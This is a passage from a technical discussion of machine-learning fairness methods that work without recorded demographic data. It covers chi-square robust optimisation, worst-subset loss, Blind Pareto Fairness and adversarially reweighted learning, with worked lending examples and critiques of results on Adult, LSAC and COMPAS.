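Lahoti and colleagues tested whether the other data reveal group membership in three data sets that record race and sex. They trained a linear model to predict each attribute separately from the other features and the label. The data sets were Adult, LSAC, which records whether law students passed the bar exam, and COMPAS, which records whether criminal defendants reoffended within two years. The table compares the model's accuracy with that of always guessing the larger group, which is right at least half the time when there are two groups.

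| Data set and attribute | Accuracy of linear prediction | Accuracy of always guessing the larger group |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, race | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Adult, sex | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| LSAC, race | 0.94 | at least 0.50 |
| LSAC, sex | 0.58 | at least 0.50 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The figures for the larger group come from other papers' versions of the data, which drop slightly different sets of records, so small differences mean little. The Adult figures follow from the ratios of 9.2 to 1 for race and 2.08 to 1 for sex in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025). For COMPAS, *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification* (2017) counts 3,175 Black and 2,103 white defendants, and *One-vs.-One Mitigation of Intersectional Bias* (2020) finds that 81% of defendants are men.

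Lahoti and colleagues conclude that groups are identifiable in Adult and LSAC but much less so in COMPAS, and they use this to explain why their method helped on the first two data sets and not on the third. The comparison with guessing supports only part of that conclusion. The prediction of sex on Adult is clearly better than a guess, probably in part because Adult has categories for husbands and wives, which Gupta and colleagues note correlate strongly with sex among married people. But the 0.90 for race on Adult and the 0.61 on COMPAS are what always guessing the largest group would score, so the gap between them reflects the groups' relative sizes. On LSAC, 0.94 for race is impressive only if well under 94% of students are white.

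Lahoti and colleagues recognized this weakness of accuracy elsewhere in their paper. They reported their main results as the *area under the ROC curve*, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, partly because a trivial prediction can have high accuracy when one class is much larger. *Dikaios* (2022), a study of how an attacker could infer race and sex from a model's outputs, reports the same problem. The usual probability cut-off of 0.5 did not infer membership correctly when the groups were unequal in size.

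But low accuracy does not show that a class is useless. In the two-area example, most people in both areas are non-members, so the best guess for everybody is "non-member", whether or not we know the area. That guess is right 90% of the time. Yet knowing the area is enough to compute the group's error rate. A ranking by area puts a random member above a random non-member about 72% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. If Lahoti and colleagues had reported this measure for race and sex too, we could learn much more about the signal from their table.

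The low figure for race on COMPAS troubled the paper's reviewers at NeurIPS. One of them asked how anyone could tell, in a given application, whether the identifiable groups include the groups of concern. The reviewer found it surprising and worrying that race was hard to identify in criminal justice data, where prior records and arrests are known to be racially biased. The meta-reviewer wrote that an explanation was "of critical importance". Lahoti and colleagues answered in a footnote to the published paper that demographic signals probably exist in COMPAS but are too weak to predict the groups well. Given the weight formula, weak prediction of individuals is a poor reason to expect the method to fail. The weights for Black and white defendants could still differ a great deal between the records on which the model errs and the rest, and an accuracy of 0.61 does not show whether they do.

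### Low loss on every subgroup

Even if the class contains the right function, the group benefits only if training achieves low loss across the class. Minimax training makes the maximum loss as small as possible, but it may still be large. If the class can use the label, it includes the people in area A who default. The lender who approves everyone is wrong about all of them, so the maximum error is 100%, while the real group's error is 47%. The subgroup with the highest error may have little to do with race. Wang and colleagues warn in their 2025 survey that when a method finds the least advantaged group without demographic data, that group may consist mainly of misclassified cases.

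A model with low loss on the training data may also do poorly on new people. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) proves a lower bound on a subgroup's worst-case disparity, even when the labels contain no noise and a perfect model exists. Many models can fit the same sample equally well and still differ sharply on a subgroup. Without assumptions about the data or the subgroup's structure, no training method can guarantee a small disparity in every case.

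A lower maximum doesn't always help the group, either. In the original example, the errors were 30% in A and 5% in B, and the group's error was 20%. Suppose the only model with a smaller maximum has an error of 25% in A and 20% in B. Minimax training would select it, but the group's error would rise to 0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 20% = 23%, and the overall error would more than double, from 10% to 21%. The group is certain to gain only if the maximum falls below its present error of 20%, which a lender who has never recorded membership doesn't know. A very low maximum, such as 2%, would still guarantee a low error for every group that the class covers.

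## Protecting every subgroup above a minimum size

A developer who cannot check whether a class contains the right function can choose a class large enough to guarantee that it does. The largest class in use contains every subset that makes up at least a minimum share s of the population, so it covers any racial group of that size, even if nothing in the records shows who belongs to it. A record can be at most 1/s times as common in such a group as in the population, so the class has to cover every weight function that never exceeds 1/s. The second premise, that some function in the class captures the signal, therefore holds by construction, and the fourth, that training reaches low loss on every subgroup in the class, becomes the difficult one.

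The developer still has to choose s. Census figures may help, and *Alpha and Prejudice* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) suggests a randomized survey. Each person flips a coin and answers truthfully on tails. On heads they flip again, and answer "member" for heads and "non-member" for tails, so no single answer reveals much. If the true share is s, the expected share of "member" answers is ¾s + ¼(1 − s), so s is twice that share minus one half. If 35% answer "member", the estimate is 20%, and with 1,000 answers its standard error is about three percentage points. However, the survey still asks about the sensitive attribute, and the coin flips probably would not satisfy Regulation B's ban on asking.

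### The people with the highest losses

Finding the worst subgroup is easy in this class, although it can be computationally hard in a much smaller class of simple rules. The worst subgroup consists of the people with the highest losses, taken in order until they make up the share s. Replacing any of them with somebody outside the set, or adding more people, cannot raise the mean loss, because nobody outside has a higher loss than anyone inside. The mean loss of this set is therefore the largest group loss over the class, and it is usually called the *conditional value at risk*. *Just Train Twice* (2021) explains that it is an upper bound on the loss of every unknown group if s is close to the size of the smallest one.

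Suppose five of ten applicants have a loss of 0.1, two have 0.2, and the other three have 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2. The mean loss is 0.33. If s is 20%, the worst subset is the two applicants with losses of 0.8 and 1.2. Their mean loss is 1.0, and no group of two or more applicants can have a higher mean loss.

A second formula gives the same number without any sorting. For a threshold t, call the amount by which a person's loss exceeds t their excess, which is zero for anyone at or below t. Then

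worst-subset loss = smallest value, over all t, of t + (mean excess over t) ÷ s

At t = 0.4 the excesses are 0.4 and 0.8, and their mean over all ten applicants is 0.12. The formula then gives 0.4 + 0.12 ÷ 0.2 = 1.0, and no other threshold gives a smaller value. The formula replaces a search over subsets with a search for a single number, t. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) describes how to adjust t together with the model during training.

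Groups smaller than s get only indirect protection. *Fairness in Survival Analysis with Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) points out that the bound covers any combination of small groups that together reach the minimum size. But it limits only their combined mean loss, so one of them may have a much higher loss than the others.

### The chi-square method

Hashimoto and colleagues protect a larger class than this. Their method is a form of *distributionally robust optimisation*, which means training against the worst distribution in a set around the observed data. Each distribution corresponds to a weight function w, and the set contains those that are not too far from weighting everyone equally. They measure how far by the *chi-square divergence*, the mean of (w − 1)² over the population, and the weight functions at distance r or less form a ball of radius r. If a subset contains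 a share p of the people, its members have weight 1/p and everyone else has weight 0, so its distance is

p(1/p − 1)² + (1 − p) = 1/p − 1

Half of the population is at distance 1, and a tenth is at distance 9.

The method needs a radius large enough for the ball to contain every group of size s or more. The paper uses (1/s − 1)². Its proof is that a group's weights w never exceed 1/s, so neither (w − 1)² nor its mean exceeds (1/s − 1)². The method then includes the group's loss when it takes the maximum. The step from the limit on w to the limit on (w − 1)² is valid only if s is at most one half. A record that never occurs in the group has weight 0 and contributes (0 − 1)² = 1, which is more than (1/s − 1)² when s is above one half.

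A smaller radius is enough. Because the weights average one, the mean of (w − 1)² equals the mean of w² minus 1. Since w is at most 1/s, w² is at most w/s, and the mean of w² is at most 1/s. The distance is therefore at most 1/s − 1, whatever the group's size. The two radii agree at one half and diverge quickly below it:

| Minimum size s | Radius in the paper | Sufficient radius | Smallest subset in the paper's ball |
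|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 20% | 16 | 4 | 5.9% |
| 10% | 81 | 9 | 1.2% |

A developer who wants to protect groups of 10% and uses the paper's radius actually protects every subset down to 1.2%. With the ten applicants and s = 20%, the paper's ball is wide enough to put all the weight on the one applicant with a loss of 1.2, so the bound is 1.2. A radius of 4 gives a bound of 1.03, close to the worst subset's loss of 1.0. Both Li and colleagues and Zhai, Dan and colleagues (in *DORO*, 2021) prove that the worst subset's loss never exceeds the chi-square bound. Hashimoto and colleagues chose the chi-square ball because it is easy to optimise and did better in their experiments than other balls of the same general type.

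Like the worst subset's loss, the largest loss over the ball has a formula with a threshold:

largest loss = smallest value, over all t, of t + √(1 + r) × √(mean of squared excess over t)

With the smaller radius, √(1 + r) equals 1/√s. The published version has 2r instead of r, probably because some authors, including Levy and colleagues, define the divergence with a factor of one half. The larger constant gives a valid but looser bound.

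People whose loss is below t have no influence on training. Above t, the square makes influence proportional to the excess, so someone 0.8 over the threshold counts twice as much as someone 0.4 over. The developer fixes t, finds the model with the smallest mean squared excess, computes the formula's value, and repeats this with other thresholds. A poor choice of t loosens the bound but never invalidates it. For convex losses (those with a single valley, as in logistic regression), the formula's value is also convex in t, so a binary search finds the best threshold. For neural networks, t is one more setting to tune. Adjusting t and the model together would be quicker, but Levy and colleagues note that this makes the chi-square version unstable, and that earlier researchers found it failed to converge.

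In the one-number model from the first section, if 90% of people want −1 and 10% want +1, average-loss training outputs −1 and leaves the minority with a loss of 2. The chi-square method outputs 0, which gives everyone a loss of 1 and raises the mean loss from 0.2 to 1.0.

The bound is tight in this example because everyone in a group has the same loss. Hashimoto and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which a group does well on average but a few of its members have very high losses. If those members make up a share s of the population, training concentrates on them even though their group needs no help.

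### What the chi-square method achieved

In the simulation of repeated training described earlier, the chi-square method kept accuracy at about 80%, whereas under average-loss training the smaller group's accuracy collapsed after about 300 rounds in most runs. According to the theory, if every group's loss is low enough in one round, enough members stay to keep each group above the minimum size, and the guarantee applies again in the next round. Hashimoto and colleagues concede that the condition is hard to verify in practice.

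Hashimoto and colleagues also ran a test with people. They trained ten simple next-word predictors on 366,361 tweets that other researchers had sorted, by estimated demographics, into African-American English and Standard American English. Each predictor used one of two training methods and one of five proportions of African-American English, from 10% to 90%. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk retyped ten tweets with help from one predictor, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using the system. Fifty workers for each predictor and each kind of tweet gave 1,000 responses, which Hashimoto and colleagues used to simulate how the user population would change over time. For the minority, the chi-square method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share who would stay from 0.7 to 0.85. Both figures fell slightly for the majority.

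This is weaker evidence than a trial with real users. The platform assigned workers to a dialect by giving them tweets to copy, so the "minority users" may not have spoken it, and nobody tracked whether people left over time. The gain also came partly from an effect the training did not target. The workers' comments suggest they valued help with slang more than help with common words.

The bound's looseness is also why Hashimoto and colleagues warn against using the method for loans, criminality or admissions. They suggest that assumptions about which people are similar could reduce the problem, but the method makes none.

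Mislabelled records are another problem, because a good model will have a high loss on them, which puts them in the worst subset. In *DORO*, Zhai and colleagues trained a neural network on 5,049 records from COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending. Worst-subset and chi-square training both gave lower and more erratic test accuracy than average-loss training, overall and for the worst-served of four groups defined by race or sex. Both methods became stable after the researchers removed 1,000 records in five rounds, each time dropping the 200 on which an average-loss model had the highest loss. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels then harmed average-loss training slightly and the other two methods much more.

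Their remedy is to set aside a chosen fraction of the highest losses and apply the worst-case objective to the rest. This improved results, but it may discard people the procedure should protect, because a small group that the model serves badly also has high losses. Without further information, the procedure cannot distinguish that group's losses from the ones it is meant to discard.

### Blind Pareto Fairness

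Martinez and colleagues begin with a more general problem, which is to minimise the largest group loss when an unknown attribute divides the population in the worst possible way into some number of groups, each of size s or more. They prove that the number of groups does not affect this minimum, as long as the population can hold that many groups of size s, because one group in the worst division consists of the share s with the highest losses and the arrangement of the others does not matter. The developer can therefore treat the problem as having two groups, the worst-off share and everyone else.

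Their algorithm, Blind Pareto Fairness, solves this as a game between a model and an adversary. The adversary gives each person a number between 0 and 1 for the degree to which they belong to the worst-off group, and these numbers must average s. In each round, the algorithm raises everyone's number in proportion to their loss, which usually makes the average too high. A projection step then replaces the numbers with the closest set that meets both constraints. The model then trains on the losses weighted by these numbers, in practice for a single pass through the data.

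Here is the projection for four people with s = 0.5, so the numbers must add up to 2. For simplicity, the losses stay the same and each round adds 0.4 times the loss.

| Person | Loss | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

In round 1 the raised numbers are 0.54, 0.58, 0.74 and 1.10, which add up to 2.96, and the projection subtracts 0.24 from each. Round 2 adds to the numbers from before the projection. Person 4 then reaches the limit of 1, and the projection subtracts all of the remaining surplus from the other three. After more rounds, persons 3 and 4 would have almost all the weight.

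Worst-subset training can produce a model that is not *Pareto efficient*, meaning that another available model lowers one group's loss without raising any other group's. Suppose two models both have a loss of 0.6 on the worst-off 20%, but on everyone else one has a loss of 0.1 and the other 0.3. An objective that gives no weight to people outside the worst subset scores the two models equally, so training may stop at the worse one. Blind Pareto Fairness prevents this by keeping every person's weight above a small positive floor. Martinez and colleagues prove that the solution is then Pareto efficient if the loss is bounded and strictly convex and any blend of two available models is also available. Squared error satisfies the condition on the loss, but neural networks generally don't satisfy the condition on blends.

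The proof that the game converges applies to a model drawn at random from all the rounds, but the paper uses the model from the last round. The proof also covers only the training data. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) proposes training models of this general kind by minimising a bound on their loss for new people.

### How small a protected group can be

If the minimum size is too small, the only solution is to guess. Martinez and colleagues prove this for log loss and squared error, and give a formula for the critical size:

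critical size = number of labels × average probability of the least likely label

With two labels and a minority-label probability that averages 0.15 over people's features, the critical size is 0.30. For any minimum subgroup size up to 0.30, the minimax model assigns each label a probability of one half for everyone.

An example of 100 people with identical records, of whom 85 repay and 15 default, shows why. The 15 who default and 15 of those who repay form a subset with evenly split labels. Their records can't distinguish them, so no model can do better on this subset than to predict one half. Doing the same for every set of features produces a subset of 30% of the population on which no model can do better than guessing. Predicting one half for everybody gives every subset the same loss, so no other subset has a higher loss than this one.

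The average minority-label probability is also the lowest error rate any model can achieve with the recorded features, so for a yes/no outcome the critical size is twice that error rate. This limit is severe because many groups that fairness law covers are smaller than the critical size in any task with noisy outcomes.

The lender's applicants illustrate the damage. Owners are 80% of applicants and 10% of them default, while renters are 20% and 20% of them repay. The critical size is 2 × (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.24. Renters are below it, so any minimum size small enough to cover them leads to uniform guessing, even though home ownership is in the data. Here are the log losses, where lower is better and guessing scores 0.69:

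| Training | Predicted chance of repaying, owners | Predicted chance of repaying, renters | Loss, owners | Loss, renters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Every subset of 30% or more | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Every subset of 20% or more | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Owners and renters are both worse off in the last two rows than in the first. The models are still Pareto efficient, because efficiency here is defined for two groups, the worst subset and everyone else. This does not guarantee efficiency for the groups people care about.

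Martinez and colleagues saw the collapse in their experiments. On Adult, the census data on income, the worst group's loss was that of a uniform guess for minimum sizes below about 0.3, and a strong learned adversary without a size limit tended towards the same result. They also measured accuracy for racial groups that the training knew nothing about, drawing each prediction at random from the model's probabilities:

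| Group and share of the data | Chi-square, s = 0.15 | Blind Pareto Fairness, s = 0.15 | Either method, s = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, 85.6% | 55.5% | 62.3% | 80.2% |
| Black, 9.6% | 57.0% | 67.5% | 88.0% |
| Asian and Pacific Islander, 2.9% | 55.5% | 62.0% | 79.1% |
| Other, 1.8% | 57.1% | 65.5% | 86.9% |

At a minimum group size of 0.15, Blind Pareto Fairness does better than the chi-square method for every group, as the Pareto condition would suggest. But its overall accuracy is only about 63%, while predicting a low income for everybody would be about 76% accurate. At 0.4, both methods do far better for every group, although three of the four groups are much too small for the guarantee to cover. Choosing a smaller minimum size to protect smaller groups therefore made the model worse for those groups.

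The make-up of the worst subset helps explain this. At a minimum size of 0.15, white people with high incomes made up 45.3% of the worst subset but 21.4% of the data, while Black people made up 5.6% of the subset and 9.6% of the data. Training mostly balanced high earners against low earners, and race had little to do with who was protected.

### The price of not knowing the groups

Martinez and colleagues also bound what a developer loses by protecting every subset instead of a known list of groups. Let R be the largest subset loss under the blind minimax model, with the minimum size equal to the share of the smallest known group. Then

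worst known group's loss under the blind model − its lowest achievable value ≤ R − lowest achievable mean loss

The proof has two steps. Every known group is at least as large as the minimum size, so its loss under the blind model is at most R. A model's largest group loss is always at least its mean loss, so even the best model for the known groups has a largest group loss of at least the lowest achievable mean loss.

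For the lender, R is 0.69 and the lowest mean loss is 0.36, so the extra loss from not knowing the groups is at most 0.33. The actual extra loss is 0.19, because a developer who knew who rented could keep the largest loss at 0.50. The bound depends on the known groups only through the size of the smallest, so a developer can estimate it without membership records. A small bound is good evidence that protecting groups without identifying them adds little loss, but a large bound is inconclusive, since the extra loss is zero if the known group is the worst subset.

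### Why the method cannot lower plain error rates

The results so far use losses that depend on the model's confidence. If the loss only counts errors, protecting every subset above a minimum size selects the same model as ordinary training. Suppose a model gives each person a definite answer and is wrong about a share e of them. If e is at least s, the worst subset consists entirely of mistakes and its error rate is 100%. If e is smaller, the worst subset contains all the mistakes and makes up its numbers with people the model is right about. So

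worst subset's error rate = the smaller of 1 and e/s

With a minimum subgroup size of s = 20%, a model with a mean error rate of 6% has a worst-subset error rate of 30%, and a model with a mean error rate of 10% has a worst-subset error rate of 50%. The more accurate of two models always has the lower worst-subset error rate, unless both have mean error rates of at least 20%. In that case, both have a worst-subset error rate of 100%, and minimax training has no basis for choosing between them.

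Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved this kind of result for a family of balls that includes the chi-square ball. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, gave the simple formula for the worst subset. For a model with overall error rate e, the worst error rate in a chi-square ball of radius r is e + √(r × e × (1 − e)), which reaches 100% when e is 1/(1 + r). With the paper's radius for groups of 10%, that happens at an error rate of 1.2%. For any model with a higher error rate, the bound is 100%, which is uninformative for every group.

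Any benefit must therefore come from the smooth loss used in training. But Hu and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and an unrestricted model, there is a minimax solution for this loss that makes the same yes-or-no decisions as the most accurate classifier. In the lender's table, protecting subsets of 30% moves the prediction for owners from 0.9 to 0.6 and the prediction for renters from 0.2 to 0.4. A lender who approves anyone above 0.5 still approves owners and rejects renters, so renters who would have repaid are no better off.

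With limited data and a restricted model, such as a linear one, minimax training can lead to different decisions from average-loss training. Hu and colleagues prove that for yes/no outcomes the minimax solution then satisfies the same optimality condition as average-loss training with a loss that penalises large errors more. This may shift the decision boundary in a minority's favour, but it also increases the influence of outliers. In their tests with linear models, minimax training had the higher mean error on all eight data sets. The difference was negligible on Adult (15.4% against 15.3%) but larger on handwritten digits (11.5% against 10.0%). When worst-case error is measured by counting errors, it rises with mean error, so the minimax models also had higher worst-case error.

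The result does not apply to randomized models. Suppose each of five models misclassifies 10% of people, and no two misclassify the same person. Each model alone has a 100% error rate on its worst 10%. If one of the five is chosen at random for each decision, nobody has more than a 20% chance of an error, so the worst 10% have an error rate of 20%. The expected number of mistakes is the same, but they are spread over half the population. Zhai and colleagues built such mixtures and achieved lower worst-subset error than average-loss training on four data sets, but with lower accuracy for the majority. They warn that people could exploit the randomness, for example by repeatedly applying for a credit card until the model approves them.

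Hu and colleagues attribute the collapse to the adversary's freedom to weight every person separately, which lets it pick out the mistakes. They propose giving the same weight to everyone in a category, such as a label or a place where the data were collected. On Adult, with the two income labels as categories, this cut the worst-case error from 30.4% to 19.1% and raised the mean error from 15.3% to 18.7%. The developer has to name the categories, however. Lahoti and colleagues instead require the weights to come from a simple function of the features and the label, which the adversary learns during training.

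## Adversarially reweighted learning

Adversarially reweighted learning, a method from Lahoti and colleagues, trains two models together. The learner is the model the developer wants, and it predicts a person's label from their features. The adversary takes the same features and the correct label, and returns a number between 0 and 1 that acts as a degree of membership in the subgroup the learner currently serves worst. Neither model receives the sensitive attribute. The adversary is useful only during training, because it needs the correct label, which is unknown for a new applicant.

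### From the adversary's outputs to the weights

The two models train in turn. With the adversary fixed, the learner adjusts its parameters to lower a weighted sum of everyone's losses. With the learner fixed, the adversary adjusts its own parameters to raise the same sum. If fᵢ is the adversary's output for person i and n is the number of people, then

weight of person i = 1 + n × fᵢ ÷ (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

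Suppose there are four people and the adversary's outputs are 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to 1.2:

| Person | Adversary's output | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 + 4 × 0.9 ÷ 1.2 | 4.00 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 0.1 each | 1 + 4 × 0.1 ÷ 1.2 | 1.33 each |

Dividing by the total keeps the average weight at 2, so the adversary cannot raise the sum by making every weight larger. The 1 at the front gives everyone in the training data a positive weight, whatever the adversary's output.

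The part after the 1 is never negative and averages one over the population, so it is a weight function like those that described racial groups earlier. Multiplying each person's weight by their loss ℓᵢ and averaging therefore gives

mean weighted loss = mean loss + subgroup loss

where the subgroup loss is (f₁ℓ₁ + f₂ℓ₂ + …) ÷ (f₁ + f₂ + …). If person 1 has a loss of 1.0 and the others have 0.2, the mean loss is 0.4, the subgroup loss is 0.8, and the learner trains on the total, 1.2.

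The method is a compromise between minimax training and minimizing average loss, because the average loss counts exactly as much as the loss of the adversary's subgroup. In the discussion of Rawls, minimax fairness selects model E over model D. But if the adversary picks out the small group, the combined objective is about 0.25 for D (0.05 + 0.20) and 0.37 for E (0.18 + 0.19), so this method selects D, which most people would probably prefer. Like the positive floor in Blind Pareto Fairness, the minimum weight of 1 ensures that people outside the worst subgroup still affect training.

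Under this formula, raising one person's output raises the subgroup loss only if that person's loss is above the subgroup's current loss. In the example the subgroup loss is 0.8, so the next update raises person 1's output and lowers the others', which increases the subgroup loss further. An adversary that could set each output separately would end with all its weight on the single person with the highest loss. Lahoti and colleagues prevent this by computing the outputs from a simple function, in their case a linear one that multiplies each feature and the label by a coefficient, adds up the results and maps the total into the range from 0 to 1. People with similar records and the same label then get similar outputs.

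### Results on three data sets

Lahoti and colleagues tested the method on Adult (40,701 records), LSAC (27,479) and COMPAS (7,215). They trained on 70% of the records with race and sex removed. They used race and sex only to score the learner on the other 30%, separately for white people, Black people, men, women and the four combinations. They ran each experiment ten times from different starting parameters and averaged the results. The learner was a small neural network, and they gave the competing methods a few extra units to make up for the adversary's parameters.

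The researchers measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), on which random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. They also chose settings such as the learning rate by overall AUC, without looking at any group. This makes the test realistic, since a developer without the sensitive attribute would have to do the same.

The table gives the AUC of the worst-served group. The chi-square method of Hashimoto and colleagues appears twice, tuned once as they recommend and once on overall AUC. Reweighting by group gives each person a weight inversely proportional to the size of their group, so it requires knowing each person's group.

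| Training method | Uses race and sex | Adult | LSAC | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | No | 0.867 | 0.790 | 0.674 |
| Chi-square, original tuning | No | 0.843 | 0.638 | 0.572 |
| Chi-square, tuned on overall AUC | No | 0.869 | 0.683 | 0.616 |
| Adversarially reweighted learning | No | 0.881 | 0.798 | 0.658 |
| Reweighting by group | Yes | 0.876 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Reweighting by group and label | Yes | 0.877 | 0.784 | 0.678 |

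The method beat the chi-square method on every dataset, and by more than ten points on LSAC. It beat average-loss training by only 1.4 points on Adult and 0.8 on LSAC, and did 1.6 points worse on COMPAS. That drop is larger than either gain, though Lahoti and colleagues describe it as no notable difference. They attribute it to noisy labels and to groups that are hard to identify from the other data, but the evidence for the second explanation is weak.

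Even the gain on Adult is a little misleading. AUC for Black women, the smallest group, rose from 0.875 to 0.942. But the worst-served group under the new method was white men, whose AUC rose only from 0.879 to 0.881. The figure of 0.867 for average-loss training is lower than any group's average, presumably because it averages the lowest score in each run, and the score for Black women varied a lot between runs.

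Beating the reweighting methods is less impressive than it sounds. Reweighting by group gives every group the same total weight whether or not the model serves it badly, so it isn't minimax training with known groups. A closer comparison comes from the paper's supplement, where Lahoti and colleagues changed what the adversary receives:

| Adversary's inputs | Adult | LSAC | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
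| Race and sex | 0.875 | 0.799 | 0.675 |
| Race, sex and label | 0.882 | 0.801 | 0.681 |
| Race, sex, label and all other features | 0.881 | 0.808 | 0.673 |
| Label and all other features | 0.881 | 0.798 | 0.658 |

Without race and sex, the method scored 0.1 points lower on Adult, 0.3 lower on LSAC and 2.3 lower on COMPAS than it did with an adversary that received race, sex and the label. The loss was small on Adult and LSAC, but on COMPAS it was larger than any gain the method made on the other two data sets.

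### What the adversary learned

On the Adult dataset, the weights fell into two clusters, one near 1 and one near 4. Since the weights average 2, about a third of the records must have been in the upper cluster. It included people the learner misclassified and everyone with a high income, even those the learner classified correctly. High earners are 23% of the data, so they probably made up most of the subgroup the adversary upweighted.

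Weighting 23% of the records by 4 and the other 77% by 1 gives the two labels nearly equal total weights, 0.92 and 0.77. Developers often balance a rare label this way by hand, without an adversary. The scores for Black women suggest that balancing the labels accounted for most of the improvement. Reweighting by group alone raised their AUC from 0.875 to 0.883, reweighting by group and label raised it to 0.932, and the adversary raised it only 0.01 further.

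Balancing changes the predicted probabilities but not the AUC. Counting high earners four times multiplies the predicted odds of a high income by roughly four, so someone whose true chance is 20% (odds of 1 to 4) gets a prediction of about 50%. The ranking of people stays the same, and so does the AUC, but a lender who approves everyone above a fixed cut-off would make quite different decisions. Similarly, if every Black woman's score fell by the same amount, the AUC within that group would not change, but more of its members would fall below the cut-off.

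Lahoti and colleagues also tested adversarially reweighted learning with wrong labels, comparing it with the chi-square method at a minimum group size of 20%. They randomly flipped a share of the training labels in the Adult dataset, trained on the resulting data, and measured AUC for women on a clean test set, with ten repetitions. Both methods got worse as the noise grew, and their results were nearly the same while fewer than 20% of the labels were wrong. Past that point the chi-square method's AUC dropped sharply, likely because the wrong labels could then fill its entire worst subset.

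A linear adversary degrades more slowly because it can't pick out the flipped records one by one. Label noise still affects it, though, since it can upweight a whole label. Flipping 20% of the labels on Adult turns 15.4% of all records into false high earners and leaves 18.4% as true ones. This means 46% of the records labelled as high earners are mislabelled, and an adversary that upweights that label gives extra weight to all of them.

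### Capacity in place of a minimum size

Adversarially reweighted learning has no minimum group size. The adversary's *capacity*, meaning how complicated a function it can compute, limits which subgroups it can single out. Lahoti and colleagues say that a more expressive adversary can single out finer subgroups but may overfit to outliers. They report that a linear adversary did best on their data, which they call small.

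The limit on the adversary is necessary even though average loss makes up half of the objective. Among the 100 applicants with identical records, 85 repay and 15 default. Each starts with a weight of 1, and the adversary distributes another 100 units. If it gives 85 units to the defaulters and 15 to the others, each group has a total weight of 100, and the learner's best prediction is one half. Everyone then has the same loss, so no other distribution would raise the objective, and training stops there. An unrestricted adversary can balance the labels this way at every combination of features at once, because doing so never takes more than the units available.

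The lender with owners and renters shows how a linear adversary avoids this. Most owners repay and most renters default, so balancing the labels means adding weight to owners who default and renters who repay. No linear rule can select only those two sets, because one that adds weight for defaulting adds it for owners and renters alike. An adversary with one hidden layer can select them, and nothing in the objective then prevents the learner from ending up guessing uniformly.

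Martinez and colleagues found in practice that adversarially reweighted learning came much closer to uniform guessing when the adversary could also read the learner's internal features. This happened in most of the four data sets, with adversaries that had one or two hidden layers of 256 or 512 units. They also compared accuracy by race on Adult, choosing the method's best settings for each size of worst subset. For a worst subset of 15%, it was right 52% to 53% of the time for every racial group, which is barely better than chance and 10 to 16 points below Blind Pareto Fairness. For a subset of 40%, it was right 69% to 78% of the time, still 10 to 13 points below.

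None of these adversaries was linear, so the experiments don't show how the version Lahoti and colleagues recommend would have performed. The two papers also use different metrics, with one reporting ranking, which balancing the labels doesn't affect, and the other reporting accuracy and log loss, which balancing makes worse.

Martinez and colleagues also object that nobody can say in advance what minimum group size an adversary corresponds to, whether it is linear or a network with two layers of 256 units. A developer who sets a minimum group size of 20% directly knows which groups the guarantee covers. The adversary's group size can be measured afterwards. If v is the part of each weight after the 1, the mean of v² is 1/p when v is spread evenly over a share p of the population and is zero elsewhere. In the four-person example the mean is 2.33, so the adversary's subgroup is as concentrated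 as a subset of 43%. But this describes one subgroup at one moment in training, and does not tell the developer which other groups the adversary could have found.

### Searching for boxes

Restricting the adversary to a linear model keeps it from collapsing but can also make it miss some subgroups. Chakrabarti (2023), in *SURE*, simulated a population of 2,500 people plus a few subgroups of 200, each in a different part of the feature space and with its own pattern of labels. Adversarially reweighted learning did well when there were two subgroups close enough together for one straight line to separate both from most of the population. It often did worse with four subgroups on different sides of the population, because no single line could separate them all.

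SURE looks for one region at a time. After a few passes of training, it separates the people the model gets right from those it gets wrong and divides each feature into intervals. For each interval, it compares the share of all mistakes that fall there with the share of all correct predictions that do, and flags the interval if the gap is at least two standard errors. Suppose the model is right about 1,000 people and wrong about 200, and people under 25 account for 10% of the correct predictions and 18% of the mistakes. The gap is 8 percentage points with a standard error of 2.9, so SURE flags the interval. With a quarter as many people, the standard error would be 5.8 points and SURE would not flag it.

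The search then continues among the people inside the worst interval, using the remaining features, until it has a box such as "under 25 and charged with a felony". Everyone in the box gets extra weight, including people the model classified correctly. If no interval passes the test, the weights don't change, so with no significant gaps anywhere the method amounts to average-loss training. In the simulation with four subgroups, 76% of the people in a typical box came from a single subgroup.

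The test is less strict than it looks, because SURE runs it many times without raising the threshold. COMPAS has 452 features after conversion to numbers, and testing each one just once would flag about ten by chance. Chakrabarti mentions that the threshold could rise with the number of features but keeps it fixed for simplicity.

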